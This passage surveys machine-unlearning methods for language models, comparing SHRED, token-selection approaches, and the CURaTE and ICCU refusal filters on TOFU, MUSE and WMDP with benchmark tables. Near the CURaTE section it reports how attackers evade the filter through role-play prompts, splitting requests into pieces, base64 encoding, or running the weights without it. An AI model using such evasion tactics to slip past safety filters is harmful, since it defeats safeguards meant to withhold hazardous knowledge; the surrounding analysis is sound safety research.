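Another way to limit damage is to leave ordinary words in the forget text alone. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) chooses the words to forget by comparing two assistant models. In one setup, the first assistant trains on all the data and the second only on the retain data. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably carries information specific to the forget set.

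Suppose a medical text gives a dose of 300 milligrams. The first assistant might predict "300" with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.1, so the method would select that token. Both would probably predict "milligrams" with similar confidence. To remove the whole phrase, the forget loss covers each selected token and the two on either side, so some ordinary words still become targets.

The assistants can be very simple. Wan and colleagues got their best overall results with models that only count short sequences of words and take up about 20 megabytes.

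Selecting tokens helped only a little on long texts. On MUSE's news articles, gradient ascent with next-word prediction on retain data lowered the retain score from 0.55 to 0.17. Selecting tokens raised it to 0.20, and the model forgot just as thoroughly. On TOFU, selecting tokens raised the retain score from 0.39 to 0.44 with the simple assistants and to 0.48 with language models as assistants. The score before unlearning was 0.46.

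This method reduces damage at its source, but it still trains on retain data during unlearning and usually needs that data for an assistant model as well. To remove medicine, the company would need an assistant model that knows biology but not medicine, which requires sorting texts just as a same-domain retain set does. The experiments didn't include removing a whole field.

Zhou and colleagues also separate the words to unlearn from ordinary ones. For MUSE, they hide each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model, and treat the word as ordinary if DistilBERT guesses it correctly. Their method then lowers the target model's raw scores for the other words and continues next-word training on the ordinary ones.

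On MUSE, those ordinary words did not replace retain data. Without a retain loss, the method reduced the retain score from 54.63 to zero on news and from 69.40 to zero on the *Harry Potter* books, compared with 43.67 and 40.20 when a retain loss was used. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the size of MUSE's forget sets. The news run with retain data removed little knowledge, as the model's score on questions about the forget articles fell only from 63.66 to 54.67.

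### How SHRED works

SHRED, from May 2026, also separates informative words from ordinary ones, but it gives the model a complete set of target probabilities at every position it trains on. The method has four steps:

1. It runs the forget text through the original model and records the probability of every token. It skips the question, or the first few tokens of a document, because the model predicts these badly for lack of context.
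2. It ranks the remaining tokens by probability and selects a fixed share with the lowest values, usually half. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms. Even in a memorised text, where every token has a high probability, these tokens usually rank below words such as "of" and "the".
3. It builds the target distributions. At each selected position, it sets the probability of the memorised token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. At all other positions, the target is the original model's prediction.
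4. It trains the model to match these targets, using the KL divergence as its only loss.

Suppose the company's forget text says a patient should chew 300 milligrams of aspirin, and the model gives only four tokens a nonzero probability where "300" appears. The table shows the targets for two versions of SHRED. The second version also removes the most likely alternatives, up to 90% of the original probability, to stop the model from stating the same fact in other words.

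| Next token | Original model | Remove the memorised token | Remove likely alternatives too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1 |

In the first version, if the memorised token has probability $p$ in the original model, the loss at that position starts at

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = -\log(1-p)$$

where $q$ is the target. For $p = 0.6$, this is 0.92. (The paper's formula compares the distributions only over tokens that remain in the target. Taken literally, that would make the loss zero from the start, because the original model already matches the target on those tokens. The calculation here therefore uses all the tokens.)

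The loss changes with the memorised token's raw score at a rate equal to the token's current probability. SHRED therefore pushes much harder on a token with 90% probability than on one with 10%, and the push weakens as the token becomes less likely, whereas gradient ascent pushes harder. SHRED should therefore be less vulnerable to forget text that the model never learned, a cause of much of the damage from over-broad forget sets, though Hu and colleagues don't test this.

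The original model's predictions on the rest of the forget text replace retain data. They directly protect the grammar and common phrases of medical writing, but they protect a biology fact that appears nowhere in the text only indirectly, through any weights that both the fact and the predictions depend on.

### SHRED compared with methods that use retain data

Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with standard methods on TOFU, where the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and on the *Harry Potter* books from MUSE. They paired another method, cross-entropy unlearning (CEU), with retain data. The forget and retain scores measure the average probability of the correct answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.594 on the forget questions about the books and 0.669 on the retain questions.

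| Method | TOFU: forget | TOFU: utility | Books: forget | Books: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no retain data | 0.181 | 0.454 | 0.030 | 0.196 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.372 |
| NPO with retain data | 0.294 | 0.557 | 0.250 | 0.446 |
| SimNPO with retain data | 0.663 | 0.613 | 0.298 | 0.512 |
| RMU with retain data | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| CEU with retain data | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
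| SHRED, no retain data | 0.055 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.519 |

On the books, SHRED had the highest retain score and forgot a little more than SimNPO, the closest competitor. On TOFU, it matched CEU. SHRED did much better than gradient ascent, and its results show that a model can forget over a million tokens of text without retain data and keep most of its related knowledge.

SHRED did worse on the news articles. It lowered the model's score for reciting them from 0.584 to 0.202, almost the same as for a model retrained without them, but it also lowered the retain score from 0.552 to 0.389, while the retrained model scored 0.550. On RWKU's famous people, CEU with retain data forgot slightly more than SHRED and kept slightly more utility, 58.2 compared with 56.5.

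The TOFU utility score doesn't show SHRED's loss of nearby knowledge. The probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74 with SHRED, but only to 0.89 with gradient difference, and it didn't fall with CEU. Gains on other questions offset this loss in SHRED's overall score, as the probability of correct answers rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for world facts.

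Hu and colleagues attribute these gains to the return of knowledge that training on fictitious authors had suppressed, and they argue that retain data about those authors keeps it suppressed. The gains are their best evidence for bias from retain data. However, the model's written answers improved much less than the probabilities did. Word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for real authors and fell from 0.90 to 0.86 for world facts. A model that hadn't first been trained on TOFU would also have no knowledge suppressed in this way to recover.

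The share of tokens that SHRED selects controls how much the model forgets. The researchers tested five shares from 10% to 100%, and those from 50% to 75% gave the best balance between forgetting and utility. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. At 100%, which is close to UNDIAL, it forgot the most and lost the most utility, because no positions were left where it was trained to keep its original predictions.

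Hu and colleagues also tried batch sizes from 1 to 40 on TOFU and found that utility was more stable with smaller batches. They suggest that averaging over a large batch leaves mainly the part of the update that all the examples share, and that this part damages general abilities. A large forget set can have the same effect. However, the paper compares runs after the same number of training steps. By then, a run with batches of 40 has processed 40 times as many examples as a run with batches of one, so batch size may not be the only cause.

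SHRED doesn't use retain data, but it still takes hours to run. On a single GPU, a run took two to four hours on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model and 8 to 16 hours on MUSE with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why SHRED barely worked on WMDP

SHRED can only lower the probability of something that appears in the forget text. This works for the *Harry Potter* books, where the text contains everything the model should forget, but a domain-wide forget set is only a sample of the field. If the company's medical texts cover aspirin but never mention a certain heart drug, SHRED has no token to select for that drug.

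Hu and colleagues ran SHRED on WMDP's cybersecurity texts with Zephyr-7B, and accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by only about 3 to 5 points. The model had started less than 20 points above random guessing, so it kept most of its measured hazardous knowledge. Higher learning rates lowered the score further, but MMLU accuracy collapsed. They concluded that WMDP is outside SHRED's intended scope.

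To find out why, they checked how many of the questions the forget texts could have taught the model to answer. They counted a match if the forget corpus contained any word from the correct answer that had at least seven letters or digits and wasn't a common word.

| WMDP subject | Questions | Answer keyword in the forget corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 46.1% |

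Many of the matches may be accidental. The researchers read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and judged only one match to be real. That question asked how to set up a tool called Empire, and a forget document showed a very similar command. The keyword "special" from an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a text about Android phone memory. The word "address" in a question about protecting a program's memory matched a text about the hardware addresses of network devices.

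From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus. The estimate is very uncertain because one real match in five could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 1% and 70%, and the first five matches aren't a random sample. They also treat 46.1% as an upper limit, but their search can miss real overlap because it ignores short words such as "hash" and "virus" and can't match the same idea in different words.

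A test on biology would help show whether missing concepts explain SHRED's weak result on cybersecurity. If they do, SHRED should do much better on biology, where keyword overlap is twice as high. The researchers ran it only on cybersecurity and didn't inspect any of the biology matches to see how many were accidental.

WMDP's forget texts and questions differ by design. RMU can still affect answers to the questions because it disrupts the model's activations on anything that resembles the forget text, but this also damages the model's knowledge of virology and computer security. SHRED acts more narrowly, which avoids some of that damage but leaves most of the model's knowledge of the target field intact.

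Adding more medical texts to the forget set would help SHRED remove more medical knowledge, but the model would also forget more biology. SHRED selects tokens by how informative they are, whether or not they are medical. With the usual setting, it selects half the eligible tokens in every passage, even in a paragraph that only explains how the kidneys filter blood. To keep that biology, the company would have to remove such paragraphs from the forget set, and this is the same sorting that makes same-domain retain data expensive.

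### Filters that leave the weights alone

CURaTE doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model never loses knowledge. A separate, much smaller model compares each prompt with a list of forget requests, and the system refuses to answer if any request is close enough. Users can still lose access to harmless knowledge if the system refuses too often.

Bae and colleagues train the small model once, before any forget request arrives. They start with 6,000 ordinary questions and have a language model write variations of each, including rewordings with the same answer and similar-looking questions with different answers. Training moves the embeddings of a question and its rewordings closer together and moves those of the similar-looking questions further away.

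To forget something, the system stores the embedding of the unlearning request, which takes 0.04 seconds. When a user sends a prompt, the system finds the stored request with the highest cosine similarity to it. It refuses if the similarity is at or above a threshold and otherwise passes the prompt to the language model.

Suppose the company stores "What is the usual dose of aspirin?" and sets the threshold at 0.8. The prompt "How much aspirin do people normally take?" might score 0.9, so the system would refuse it. The prompt "Which atoms make up aspirin?" might score 0.5, so the system would answer it as usual.

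The lookalikes serve a similar purpose to neighbour questions in a retain set, but they don't have to be about the forgotten subject. When Bae and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with randomly chosen questions, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 90% to 58%.

After three rounds of unlearning requests on TOFU, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.509 to 0.043 for the forgotten authors and only from 0.973 to 0.961 for the retained ones. Scores for real authors and world facts didn't change. The filter was less precise on TruthfulQA, where the score on harmless questions worded like the forget questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

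Bae and colleagues also removed four school subjects in ScienceQA: biology, physics, chemistry and economics. Each forget set nominally covers a whole subject, with 1,192 questions for biology alone, but the test used reworded versions of the stored questions, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a biology question unlike any of them. The system would probably answer it, because the knowledge is still in the model.

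Attackers can also disguise their prompts. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught 78% of attacks that asked the model to play a role but only 41% of those that split the request into pieces. Prompts encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, were much harder to detect. Anyone who has the model's weights can also run it without the filter.

### Filters for a whole field

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) uses general rules instead of a list of questions, which suits a large field better. It groups the forget examples by meaning and has a language model write a rule for each group, such as one covering requests for detailed instructions to make hazardous agents. The system stores the rules and the centre of each group. When a prompt is close to any centre, a language model uses the rules for the nearest groups to decide whether to refuse.

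With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this filter refused 96.8% of the biology questions in WMDP, 97.1% of the cybersecurity questions and 93.4% of the chemistry questions. Using both checks, it refused 3.1% of MMLU questions, fewer than when checking the distance alone (5.0%) or checking the rules for every prompt (27.4%).

This is the strongest result on a whole field for any method here that uses no retain data, but the test was easier than WMDP's usual one. The forget sets contained 1,273, 1,987 and 408 examples, the same as the numbers of questions in the benchmark. The rules therefore seem to come from the test questions, which Li and colleagues kept out of training. A fairer test would use rules written from WMDP's documents, or rules written from half of the questions with the filter tested on the other half.

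The MMLU average could also hide many refusals in subjects close to the forget domain. If all subjects count equally, a filter that refused every question in virology and computer security and none in the others would have an average refusal rate of only 3.5%.

Pan and Wang also compared their filter with O3, the retain-free method of Gao and colleagues. O3 trains an adapter to forget, and a detector sets the adapter's strength according to how closely the prompt resembles the forget data. The detector takes the place of retain data. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-14B.

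| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| O3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| ICCU filter | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 73.1 |

O3 reduced all three hazardous-knowledge scores to about chance and kept roughly three-quarters of the model's MMLU margin over chance, while gradient ascent kept none of that margin. Training without retain data can therefore suppress knowledge of a whole field without destroying the model, though with a considerable loss of general skills.

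Part of O3's forgetting may depend on the exact wording of the questions. On ScienceQA, O3 lowered accuracy on the forget questions to between 5% and 21%, but Bae and colleagues found that it was much less effective when they reworded the questions.

A method that leaves the weights unchanged can still need retain data. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's activations while it answers. The method uses a reference computed from WMDP's retain corpus of ordinary computing text to determine where to move the activations. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.1%.

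### Retain questions for choosing the settings

Methods that train without retain data still have settings, and choosing them well requires testing the model on questions it should still answer. SHRED's users must choose a version and the share of tokens to select. Hu and colleagues recommend 50%, based on the runs' scores for both forgetting and utility.

CURaTE needs a similarity threshold, which Bae and colleagues set to 0.9 for RETURN and ScienceQA and 0.8 for TOFU and TruthfulQA. They compared thresholds by F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that are correct with the share of forget questions that the system refuses. Calculating this score requires both forget and retain questions. They also tried 0.8 on every benchmark, as a developer without such questions might, and the F1 score was 0.96 on TOFU but 0.80 on ScienceQA, the benchmark closest to removing a whole field.

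Testing a threshold takes far less computation than training on retain data, since the language model doesn't change. But the company would still have to decide which physiology and microbiology questions its model should answer, and write enough of them to notice when the filter starts blocking such questions.
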